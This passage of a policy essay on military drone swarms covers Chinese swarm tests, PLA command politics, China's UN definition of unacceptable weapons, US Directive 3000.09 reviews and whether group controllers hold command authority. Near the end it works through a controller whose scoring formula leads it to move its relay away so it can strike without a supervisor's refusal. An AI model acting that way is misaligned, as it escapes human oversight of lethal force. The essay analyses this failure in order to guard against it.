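| June 2017 | 119 | Small fixed-wing CETC drones took off from catapults and flew in formation | State media |
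| September 2020 | A launcher for 48 | CETC drones left tubes on a truck, and others left a helicopter | A CETC video |
| Broadcast 20 January 2026 | More than 200 | One soldier directed fixed-wing drones from several trucks | State television |
| 25 March 2026 | Up to 96 per command vehicle | The Atlas system went from finding a target to striking it | State television |
| November 2026 | 116 | Underwater drones set a world record | Hively |

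Asia Society's *PLA Watch #14* (2026) attributes the January test to the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university whose researchers also tested language models as planners. The test may not have taken place on the day it was broadcast. DroneXL (2026) reports that the trucks launched their drones simultaneously. Each truck carries 48 drones, according to Particle.news' *China Publicizes 200-Drone AI Swarm Controlled by One Soldier*, so a group of more than 200 needs at least five trucks.

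Atlas uses a newer truck, the Swarm-2, which also carries 48 drones, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026). Launching 96 drones therefore takes two trucks, plus the command vehicle and a support vehicle. As in the American OFFSET trials, the phrase "one operator" doesn't count the drivers, loaders and repair crews.

State broadcaster CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) lists shots of a truck launching drones and of an operator. Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* gives the order of events as target identification, launcher activation, drone deployment and strike. These steps make Atlas a fuller demonstration than the 2017 formation flight, which involved no target, but they could all have been scripted.

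### Jamming, losses and three similar targets

SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that the organisers of the Atlas demonstration put three similar-looking targets in a strike zone. If the task was to hit the right one, a group of drones choosing at random would succeed one time in three, and a group with the answer loaded beforehand would succeed every time. A single success is therefore weak evidence against luck and no evidence against a preloaded answer. The result would have been far more informative if the targets had been moved after launch, out of the operator's sight.

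Large numbers can also hide a lack of coordination. Suppose 96 drones attack eight targets, with 12 drones on fixed routes to each, and a referee switches off 24 drones at random. Each target still has about nine attackers, so all eight are probably hit even though no drone has adjusted to the losses. With 96 targets and one drone for each, the same loss would leave 24 targets untouched. A group on fixed routes would miss the 24 targets assigned to the lost drones, while a coordinating group could reassign the remaining drones and miss only the 24 least important targets. The value of the missed targets would therefore show whether the group was coordinating.

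Particle.news reports that the developers of the 200-drone group tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that the drones negotiate with one another. Nobody outside China has verified these claims. The jamming claim would be much more useful if it included the jammer's power and distance, the number of drones that dropped out, and whether the jammer blocked satellite navigation, the drones' radios or both.

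In a state-media video quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), CETC engineers say their 96 drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal." That is plausible if only the link to the operator is down. If the links between drones are down too, the drones can coordinate only if they can observe one another. Otherwise each one acts independently, as in a salvo.

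CETC was more cautious in a September 2026 article about the whole field, which Liang summarised. It warned that systems that look impressive are not necessarily effective in combat, and complained of duplicated projects and hype. It claimed that swarms of identical drones can recover from losses and interference by themselves. But it conceded that mixed groups still have trouble where an enemy denies them communications, that small targets are hard to recognise in cluttered surroundings, and that tactics against an adapting opponent are still being studied. CETC sells these systems, so its admissions are more convincing than its claims. By CETC's account, the launcher hunt, which had only one relay and one jammer, would be among the harder missions.

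Two other Chinese activities took place in less controlled conditions. State television reported in July that meteorologists had used drone swarms to observe a typhoon throughout its landfall. A typhoon is unpredictable, but it cannot deliberately attack the relay as an enemy could. Asia Society reports that in January a naval unit practised against an opposing force that sent several attack drones low over the sea. That exercise was meant to test the ship's defences, so it is poor evidence of how well the drones worked together.

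### Obedient machines and a distrustful party

A Communist Party committee oversees major decisions inside a PLA unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. The committee cannot meet every time a group controller reassigns a drone. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that *PLA Daily* has run at least four articles since 30 July 2026 in favour of giving frontline commanders more freedom. One, by two air force researchers, describes how Ukrainian units using the Delta battlefield system can strike without asking again if the target is in their assigned area and they already have the authority. A commander would give the launcher hunt the same kind of prior authorisation.

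In an October article, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They were writing about units of people, and wanted strategic and campaign-level operations to stay under central command. The proposal would be risky if applied to software controlling a group of drones. If the same software detected the threat and received the wider authority, a false alarm would give it permission to fire, and an enemy could trigger the change with a decoy.

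Pacific Forum notes that many observers see a tension between the party's plans for a world-class military and its preference for loyalty over competence and for central control over mission command. Software might resolve this tension, because it carries out its settings and has no personal ambitions or loyalties. In the earlier example with four strike drones, raising the price of a drone from 2 to 2.5 withdrew the second drone from launcher A. A central staff could send that change to every group controller in a region overnight, without input from any lieutenant. The controllers would still make decisions at the front, but with settings chosen by the central staff. Saunders, in *PLA Watch #17*, describes a common assumption that the party gives the PLA some autonomy in military matters in exchange for loyalty. The party could reduce that autonomy by controlling the settings centrally,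 without dismissing any officers.

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a CSET essay for *Foreign Affairs* by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, makes a similar argument. As Lim summarises it, China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The purges are consistent with this account. The Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, normally has seven members. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two members, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and only Xi and one other member remain.

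The same leaders also have reasons to distrust the machines. They cannot punish software the way they can arrest a general who disobeys. A swarm that keeps going without a signal may attack after Beijing has decided to stop. Central settings also give power to the engineers who write them. *PLA Daily* objects that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. Lim takes this as a sign that the PLA has not accepted the idea of replacing commanders.

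Lim adds that officers who fear a purge may report what their superiors want to hear, and that AI trained on such reports will repeat the errors. Software that works from sensor data is less exposed to this problem. A group controller in flight is therefore unlikely to be affected much by a false readiness report, but the decision to buy or use it may be based on one. At the end of 2025 the commission issued rules against "fabricated training results". If a unit scripts a swarm trial and reports it as unscripted, Xi may know little about how the swarm performs under jamming.

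Both readings fit headquarters software better than drone groups. The purges removed generals, while a group controller takes over decisions that a lieutenant would make. Replacing lieutenants does little to protect Xi from a disloyal general, who could still order the launch. The need for speed and the risk of jamming are more likely reasons to delegate to drone groups. Shi and Zhao's article suggests how the PLA could accept this, by giving a group freedom within its square while keeping central control of the campaign.

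### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China set out its position on autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes banning "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic traits of unacceptable weapons and proposes banning those that have all five.

| Trait | Launcher hunt with a working recall order | The same group after losing its relay |
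|---|---|---|
| Enough lethal force | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | No | No, since people controlled the first part |
| No way to end the operation once it starts | No | Perhaps, from then on |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it has a target profile | No |
| Learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No, if its software stays fixed | No |

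A drone group that people can recall is therefore not unacceptable, even if it chooses every target itself or attacks the wrong vehicle half the time. Without a recall order, its target profile would probably still keep it outside the proposed ban. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already violate the law of war, so the ban would add little. Lawfare criticised the same five traits as very narrow when they appeared in an earlier Chinese position paper. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that the requirement for all five traits did not change through the 2025 talks, and that it leaves wide scope for weapons that a person only supervises.

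The paper's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". The launcher hunt meets this standard only while its radio links work. Once the relay is gone, people can no longer suspend the attack, at least for any drone out of reach, and the hunt fits neither category. A rule that drones hold fire when they lose contact would make them safer, but the software would be suspending the attack, and the paper requires that people be able to do so.

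The paper is also inconsistent about scouts. It counts observation as a link in the "killing chain", yet gives reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy outside that chain. That may well be true of a scout that maps a coast, but the scouts in the launcher hunt find targets for the strike drones, so by the paper's own description they are part of the chain.

China's *Working paper* (2025) restates general principles and offers no new definition. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the UN review conference of November 2026 ended without starting treaty negotiations. China could state, without waiting for a treaty, whether a swarm that completes its mission "even with zero signal" counts as always under human control.

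## Whether a drone group counts as one weapon system

Officials must decide what counts as the weapon before they can apply a rule about autonomous weapons to a swarm. The answer is obvious for a single missile, but in the launcher hunt the weapon could be each strike drone, all eight drones with their group controller, or everything from the first sensor to the explosion. Under American policy, the choice can determine whether senior officials examine the software that picks the targets.

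### What triggers the senior review

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a person watches and can stop still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need that person's input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track objects, rank the selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

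Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before entering service. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering examine the design with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research and engineering, and the officials examine test results, training, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are some defensive weapons and non-lethal electronic attacks on equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases.

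When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers and users *intend* it to do, so one weapon can fit both definitions. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision. The directive partly addresses this overlap by requiring the review for any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A group controller with a setting that switches off the supervisor's approval would therefore probably need the review, even if most units left approval on.

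### Three ways of counting the launcher hunt

The directive does not define "weapon system" itself but relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. That definition could cover a single drone and its launch tube, but it fits the group at least as well, since a strike drone that gets its targets from a controller is not self-sufficient without that controller.

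| What counts as the weapon system | What it contains | Where target selection happens | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone | One strike drone and its warhead | Outside it | Looks semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| The group | Eight drones and the group controller | In the controller | Autonomous, with senior review |
| The whole chain | Also the headquarters, its software, its other sensors and its staff | Wherever the target first got onto the list | Autonomous if no person chose the target |

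The second and third counts give the same answer if the controller finds its own targets. They differ if software at headquarters sends the group a list of launchers that nobody has checked, and the controller only divides them among the drones. The group then looks semi-autonomous, as each drone did, because the selection happened one level up.

### When every drone attacks only its assigned target

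Suppose each strike drone is instructed only to fly to its assigned target, attack it, and return if the target isn't there. The controller assigns the first drone to attack launcher A. An official who examines only that drone will find nothing in it that chooses between targets. It resembles a missile with coordinates loaded before launch.

Yet the drone doesn't fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person selected launcher A. It doesn't fit the definition of an autonomous weapon either, because it doesn't select targets. The controller selects targets but has no warhead. If it runs on a computer on the ground, an official might decide that it isn't a weapon system, which would put it outside the directive. The mission has one component that selects targets and four that engage them, but none that does both. Only the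 group as a whole selects and engages targets without a person, which is what the definition was written to cover.

The same eight drones can also be semi-autonomous. If the supervisor marks launcher A, launcher B and the truck as targets, the controller may decide which drone attacks which target and in what order, because the directive allows software to prioritise and time attacks on targets that an operator has selected. If the supervisor marks only the two launchers and the controller later sends a spare drone to the truck, the software has selected a target. An order to attack all launchers of a certain model also leaves the selection to the software, since a type of target does not count as a specific target group under the directive. A group is therefore autonomous if its software builds the target list, but not if the software only assigns drones to targets already on it.

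Whether the group counts as one system also affects what a review would find. Suppose testers assign 100 objects to a strike drone, one after another, and it hits 98 of them. In the earlier example with 200 civilian vehicles, the target profile marked 19 objects, 10 of them civilian. If the controller assigned targets from those 19 at random, about 52 per cent of the drone's attacks would hit civilian vehicles, and each of those hits would count as a success in the drone's own test.

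The Pentagon may already treat drone groups as single systems. The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is more common in groups than in single weapons. It also requires officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from the senior review. A written decision should therefore exist for each American drone group that skipped the review, but the public has not seen one.

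### New drones and new software

A review approves a particular version of a weapon. The directive requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. It does not list the number of drones or the mix of types among these changes.

Suppose the army replaces one of the scouts with a model that has a better infrared camera. The new camera produces different detections, so the controller builds a different list and the strike drones attack different objects. If each drone is a separate weapon system, nothing that needed a review has changed, because the strike drones are the same and the scout is unarmed. If the group is the weapon system, its behavior has changed, and officials would have to judge whether the difference was substantial.

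Settings are harder still to classify. In the earlier example, raising the truck's value from 2 to 3 put the truck into the plan of attack. The change left the algorithm as it was, but it added a kind of target that the group would otherwise have ignored. A sensible review would approve a range for each setting and treat any value outside that range as a new version.

Counting the group as one system makes testing much more expensive. Under the directive, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require extra tests for every new "operating state", meaning a new status of the system. Suppose each drone has five states: waiting, flying, doing its task, out of contact and returning. With four types of drone, testers who examine each type separately have 20 states to cover. For the whole group, a state is a combination of what all eight drones are doing. Even if drones of the same type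 are interchangeable, there are

$$15\times 5\times 5\times 70=26{,}250$$

combinations, where the factors are for the two scouts, the relay, the jammer and the four strike drones. Adding one drone of a new type raises the first figure from 20 to 25 and the second from 26,250 to 131,250. A simulator could run all of them, but nobody could fly them all. Testers might fly only the combinations in which the simulated group changed its targets.

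Some groups will not have a fixed membership. CSIS, the Washington think tank, wants software that would let an Army scout drone direct a Navy munition that was closer to the target. Under the directive, each service submits its own weapons for review, so two approved systems could combine into a third that neither service had submitted. Reviewers could deal with this by approving a controller for use with any drone that meets stated conditions, such as a maximum error in reporting positions.

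### Where to draw the boundary

Kallenborn's test for a swarm is one way to decide whether a drone group is a single system, but it is a poor guide to what needs a review. The test is whether the drones adjust to one another by communicating, which testers can check by cutting the links. It would count two groups as one system even if they exchange positions only to avoid colliding. It might also leave out strike drones that take their targets from one computer on the ground and never contact each other, even though they need a review most.

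In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande of CSIS propose extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions. They argue that the existing definition already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. They think officials apply it to drones and missiles because those are the visible parts of the system. Under their wording, a drone group's controller would count as a weapon wherever it ran.

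Bondar and Mande go on to say that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. This is too broad, because even a program that schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill. If a chain contained 30 programs, each updated every three months, officials would have to assess 120 updates a year, or about one every three days. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy immediately, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine, and reviewing every link in the chain would slow those experiments. A narrower boundary would cover only the components whose output can change which object a drone attacks or whether a person can stop the attack. In the launcher hunt, that would still include the scouts and the relay, but not the program that schedules fuel deliveries.

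Tan proposes a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would keep its categories but specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and where AI agents that plan and propose actions belong. Defining the target group more precisely would settle many disputes about drone groups, such as whether drones may keep hunting a tank formation after it has scattered. It would not settle the hard case, where the dispute is over who selected the targets rather than how broad the selection was. Tan anticipates this problem and warns that individual weapons could become parts of a larger mesh, which would strain any policy built around the single weapon system.

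The boundary already matters to companies that supply software. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and Tan notes that the directive's definitions entered that debate. A language model is not itself a weapon, so whether it is "in" one depends on whether the weapon is each drone or the whole group. If a model wrote the target list for the launcher hunt, it would be outside every drone but inside the group. A contract that barred a model from autonomous weapons without defining where a weapon ends could be read as allowing or forbidding this use.

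### Responsibility without counting

A Pentagon official gave a different answer in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. On this view, the commander who orders the launcher hunt has the same duties towards civilians whether the Pentagon counts the drones as one weapon or eight.

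That is right about who is responsible for an attack, but the review happens earlier and determines what the commander can know. If the drones passed their tests one at a time, the commander would know that they hit the assigned object 98 per cent of the time, but might never learn that more than half the assigned objects could be civilian.

The same official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive's definitions don't require a person to approve every target, and they provide for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. If a person did approve every target, all American drone groups would be semi-autonomous, and it would hardly matter whether a group counted as one weapon system.

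### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September, for updating the directive. It also requires the defence secretary to review the directive every year after that. One of the memorandum's aims was to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that the Pentagon could analyse the risks properly in 90 days, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on civilians or on American and allied troops. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions and set a deadline of 26 June. The first question covered friendly fire caused by weapons or by software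 that only recommends targets, so his concern extended beyond the drone to the rest of the chain.

Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite, telling NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, but also saw a chance for Congress to put human judgement over the use of force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just moved towards this with a draft defence bill, finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, and would require weapons to allow a person to intervene and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

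In the hard case, the strike drones have no selection logic to record, so that last requirement would achieve nothing if each drone counted as a separate system. It would work only if the system included the controller. The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an adapting enemy, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

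In mid-August *DoW Issuances*, the list of directives kept by the Department of War (formerly Defense), still showed the January 2023 version of the directive. By early December, three months after the deadline, the department did not appear to have published a revision. The public definitions are therefore still the 2023 ones, which contain no rule for counting drones in a group.

### Reviews under Article 36

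Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a review. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires a legal review whenever the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

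Article 36 works better for groups than the American definitions do, because it covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. Even if lawyers had approved every drone in the launcher hunt years ago, sending them out under a controller that picks their targets could be a new method of warfare, so nobody would need to settle whether the group was one weapon or eight. The weakness of Article 36 is enforcement, since each state reviews its own weapons, no international body checks the result, and states do not have to publish it.

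Because the article refers to "some or all circumstances", a review can also set conditions for use. Suppose a reviewer wanted at least nine out of ten marked objects to be real launchers, although the law sets no such percentage. The earlier target profile recognised 90 per cent of launchers and mistook 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. With ten launchers in the square, it would meet the reviewer's standard only if there were no more than 20 civilian vehicles, a tenth of the number in that example. A reviewer who examined only one strike drone and its assigned target would have no reason to make this calculation.

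### Geneva after the November conference

A treaty could give every country the same definition of what counts as one weapon system. Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there need consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention can block an agreement. Tan notes that negotiators were still discussing definitions in 2025. One version of their draft text described an autonomous weapon as a combination of one or more weapons and technological components, which would fit a drone group together with its controller.

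The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

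Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributed the failure to both Russia and the United States. China's narrow definition would leave most drone groups outside a ban, whether each group counted as one weapon system or several.

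The US Air Force's timetable for CCA software shows that armed forces will buy group controllers before 2028. Until there is an agreement, each country's reviewers will decide for themselves whether a drone group counts as one weapon system, and allies may decide differently. If one ally reviews its controllers and another reviews only its drones, a joint mission could put the second ally's drones under the first ally's controller without anyone having reviewed that combination.

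## Whether control of a group is where command authority begins

Reviewers could agree that eight drones are one weapon and still disagree about the software that runs them. It may be only an elaborate aiming device, or it may hold some of the authority of the lieutenant it replaces. The argument for authority runs as follows:

1. To command a force is to make the six decisions for it.
2. Group controllers make several of the six.
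3. They make them with real latitude, so they do more than carry out choices a person has already made.
4. Group controllers therefore hold part of a commander's authority.

The premises are about making decisions, while the conclusion is about authority. Much of the dispute concerns whether one follows from the other.

### Objections and replies

Lawyers will object that command is a legal status, which NATO doctrine gives only to members of the armed forces. On this view, a battalion's colonel has command of it even while asleep, and an impostor who directs it skillfully does not. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that states agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained".

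But legal responsibility does not always depend on formal status. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person "effectively acting as a military commander" can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under that person's control, so the impostor could be liable. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes this doctrine as a model for defining human control of autonomous weapons. Liability depends on whether a superior had effective control, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. In the launcher hunt, a commander who has lost the relay may no longer have effective control. A commander who never learned that 10 of the 19 marked objects were civilian vehicles may still be at fault for not asking.

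Under the doctrine, a commander need not hold rank but must be human. The legal objection therefore defeats the conclusion as worded, but it leaves open the weaker claim that software may be doing a commander's work when no person has enough control or knowledge to do it.

Another objection is that drones are not subordinates, because they can neither obey nor refuse an order. A gunner who aims eight guns does not command them. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) applies the US Army's principles for leading people to autonomous weapons. These principles include mutual trust and disciplined initiative, and neither has an obvious meaning between a controller and a strike drone.

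This objection is strongest for decisions about acceptable losses. Software that gives up a drone to destroy a launcher has not done what a lieutenant does by sending a soldier to a probable death. But these decisions still affect people, even when only machines carry them out. The people near the barn face the same danger whether soldiers or drones attack the launcher. If the controller pulls drones away from a convoy they are protecting to avoid losing them, the convoy's drivers bear the risk.

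A commander can set the rules without foreseeing the results, as when an early success turned the truck into a target. This is a reply to a critic who might say that the commander fixed the software's latitude in advance by setting the limits, and that the software only calculates what follows from them.

Armed forces could measure how much latitude a commander's settings leave the software. They could show the commander 50 simulated situations from the launcher hunt, ask what the group would do in each, and then run the software. A commander who predicts 48 correctly is making most of the choices through the settings, while one who predicts only 30 has approved a system that does something unexpected in the other 20. The wrong predictions would also show which limits to tighten. Each test would need new situations, or commanders would memorise how the simulator behaves.

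The last objection, that a person can cancel whatever the controller decides, does not show that the controller lacks authority, because delegated authority is normally revocable. A lieutenant has authority even though a general can cancel the lieutenant's decisions. Cancelling also requires a working link and enough time, and the Patriot crews had about 15 seconds.

But the comparison with the lieutenant also counts against the argument. A general who delegates gives authority to someone who accepts it and can be held accountable. When people hand decisions to a group controller, no one receives the authority. The controller is better described as making some of a commander's decisions under authority that people still hold, even when they cannot use it.

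### A minefield, a warship, a salvo and a sergeant

Counting how many of the six decisions a machine makes can mislead, because the use of force may outweigh the rest. A minefield can kill for decades with no operator present, even though the people who laid it chose the place and the number of mines, and each mine only reacts to what passes over it. In the early 2000s DARPA developed anti-tank mines that detected a gap in the field by radio and hopped to close it. Those mines divided a task among themselves, but that matters much less than their ability to kill whoever drives over them.

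A warship's air-defence system in automatic mode is a harder case for the argument. It can assign interceptors to incoming missiles, time the shots and fire without human approval. These are three of the six decisions, and the system has wide latitude in making them because no person could compare the possible assignments in time. Yet navies have used such systems since the 1980s without considering them to hold part of the captain's command. The captain chose the mode, is on board and can switch the system off. The goal of protecting the ship stays the same, and few civilian objects move like a missile on its final approach.

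Some missiles may have divided targets among themselves just as early. Accounts of the Soviet P-700 Granit, an anti-ship missile, describe one missile in a salvo climbing to look for ships and passing targets to the others. If the enemy shot it down, another took its place. How well this worked is uncertain. If the accounts are right, the salvo had a group controller, but the salvo could not keep a reserve, change its goal or turn back, and its flight lasted only minutes.

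A human squad leader makes all six decisions, within goals that the platoon leader sets. But in the US Army only officers hold command in the formal sense, so a sergeant in charge of nine soldiers is not a commander. The sergeant still has authority. The soldiers must obey lawful orders, the sergeant must refuse unlawful ones from above, and a court can try the sergeant for giving a criminal order. Making the six decisions is therefore not enough for command in the legal sense. The sergeant also has duties to other people, which a group controller does not have.

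### Which decisions software makes today

The argument also depends on how much current systems do. The table compares Swarmer's trench attacks in Ukraine, the American CCA flights of 2026 and DARPA's OFFSET exercise of 2021.

| Decision | Swarmer, in combat | CCAs, in tests | OFFSET, in an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate goals | People set the pattern of search and attack, and software plans the route | Pilots or ground operators give the directives | People wrote a plan in phases, and the commander could start each one |
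| Division of tasks | Software picks the bomber, from drones that people chose and loaded | Mostly untested, since most flights used one CCA | Software usually chose the robots, and sometimes the commander did |
| Timing | Software | People choose when to give directives, and software times the manoeuvres | The commander for each phase, with software carrying out the tasks |
| Acceptable losses and risks | Not reported | Not reported | Hardly tested, since staff revived "neutralised" drones |
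| Use of force on a given target | A person, but perhaps before anyone has seen the target | A person, within parameters that may be broad | Only simulated |
| When to stop | Not reported, except that the group adapts to a low battery | Officially a person, at all times | The commander could redirect robots |

Software clearly makes some decisions about how to divide tasks in Swarmer's system and OFFSET, and about timing in Swarmer's. None of the three systems clearly chooses the mission's goals or decides for itself to use force on a target. The claim that group controllers make several of a commander's decisions is therefore only partly true of these systems. It fits the hypothetical launcher hunt better.

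The biggest gap in the evidence concerns acceptable losses. All three systems must handle the loss of a drone somehow, even if only by ignoring it, but readers cannot tell from the public accounts who chose the response. A buyer could close this gap by asking for the default settings and the names of the people who approved them.

### A threshold, a continuum or a different line

The case for treating group control as a threshold is that it involves choices that don't arise with a single drone. Software that flies one drone can put that drone at risk, but software that controls a group can also sacrifice one drone to help another, keep some in reserve or concentrate several on one target. Commanders spend much of their time on such choices. Group control also gives each supervisor more decisions to check.

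But the threshold is in the wrong place for several cases. A hundred drones mapping a coastline would be over it, and so would the Granit salvo. A single uncrewed ship with permission to attack would be below it, although after 20 days without contact its software would be making many of a captain's choices. Even one drone can rank targets, as the Swedish ALMA did. Adding drones makes some decisions possible and makes supervision harder, but neither effect reliably begins with the second drone.

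If authority is a matter of degree, these cases are easier to place. The degree would depend on which decisions software makes, how long it works without contact, how well people can predict it and how much harm it can do. Officials who need a line could still draw one, just as a legislature can set a speed limit of 100 km/h without believing that 101 is a different kind of driving. But a single scale would hide important differences. A mapping group that divides every task and a mine that decides only whether to explode might get the same score. Officials would do better to set a separate limit for each of the six decisions.

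A stricter answer is that authority begins only where software sets objectives or directs people. This fits the squad leader, whose authority consists largely of other people's duty to obey. Suppose the controller in the launcher hunt runs out of strike drones and messages a rocket battery's crew to fire at launcher B. If the crew treats the message as a request, an officer still decides whether to fire. If standing orders require the crew to comply, software is directing soldiers who may draw return fire, though the commander who issued those orders remains responsible. Delivery apps already assign work to people in this way without holding any rank over them.

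The part of the answer about objectives is less stable. "Destroy launcher A" is an objective for a strike drone but only a means for the commander, so every controller sets objectives at some level. Software can also change an objective without anyone having delegated that choice to it. One command-post program turned an order to keep the air defences quiet into a count of launchers destroyed.

The continuum view best explains how decisions pass to software, because adding a second drone makes no decisive difference. The stricter view better describes authority in the military sense, at least once people must obey the software. DARPA's planned theatre-level system for directing many swarms would come closer to that point than Swarmer's three drones, especially if it also assigned tasks to crewed units.

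### One error or a hundred

The number of drones also matters because a shared controller can make them all fail together. Suppose that a controller has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a mission, and that every drone it directs fails with it. A hundred drones could each have their own controller, share ten controllers or share one.

| Arrangement | Average number of failed drones | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all 100 fail |
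|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate controllers | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| 10 controllers with 10 drones each | 1 | 10% | Practically zero |
| One shared controller | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The chance that ten or more drones fail is less than one in ten million with separate controllers, but 1 per cent with one shared controller. At that rate, a complete failure is more likely than not within 69 missions. An average error rate from testing would not reveal this difference because it would be the same for all three arrangements.

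As with the motherships, these figures assume independent failures, and copies of the same program may fail together anyway.

A shared controller has advantages that the table leaves out. Engineers have only one program to check and correct, and a supervisor will notice 100 drones turning the wrong way sooner than one. Commanders may accept the risk of all the drones failing together if a failed drone only flies home. But if a failed drone attacks the wrong vehicle, 100 wrong attacks in one afternoon could start or widen a war, while the same number spread over 100 missions might not. Splitting the group among ten controllers limits the damage of any one failure to ten drones, but the group loses some coordination.

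### Intruders and wrong goals

An enemy who broke into the controller could direct the whole group rather than a single drone. Unlike a random fault, an intruder could also disguise the interference. Raising the truck's value from 2 to 3, for example, would add it to the plan and look like an ordinary change of settings. Armed forces can require two people to sign each change digitally, and have every drone refuse settings without both signatures.

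Suppliers also have access to the software. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on military AI, calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts protect commanders against a supplier switching off the software, but not against an update that an intruder has altered.

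A controller may also pursue the wrong goal while working exactly as built, with no intruder. In the earlier formula for scheduling scouts and relays, suppose a strike is worth 3.6 points and the supervisor refuses one proposal in three. If the software allows for refusals, a strike that needs approval is worth 2.4 points on average. If a drone beyond the relay's range may attack under advance permission, its strike is worth the full 3.6 points minus 1 for the lost contact, or 2.6. The highest-scoring schedule therefore moves the relay away before the attack.

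The software would avoid the supervisor without being told to, because its formula counts a refusal as lost points instead of as information that the strike is wrong. If tests measured only launchers destroyed, the schedule would look like an improvement. Cancelling advance permission whenever contact fails would remove the incentive to avoid the supervisor. Raising the penalty for lost contact above 1.2 points would remove it only for this strike and this rate of refusal.

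### What cheating by AI agents can tell us

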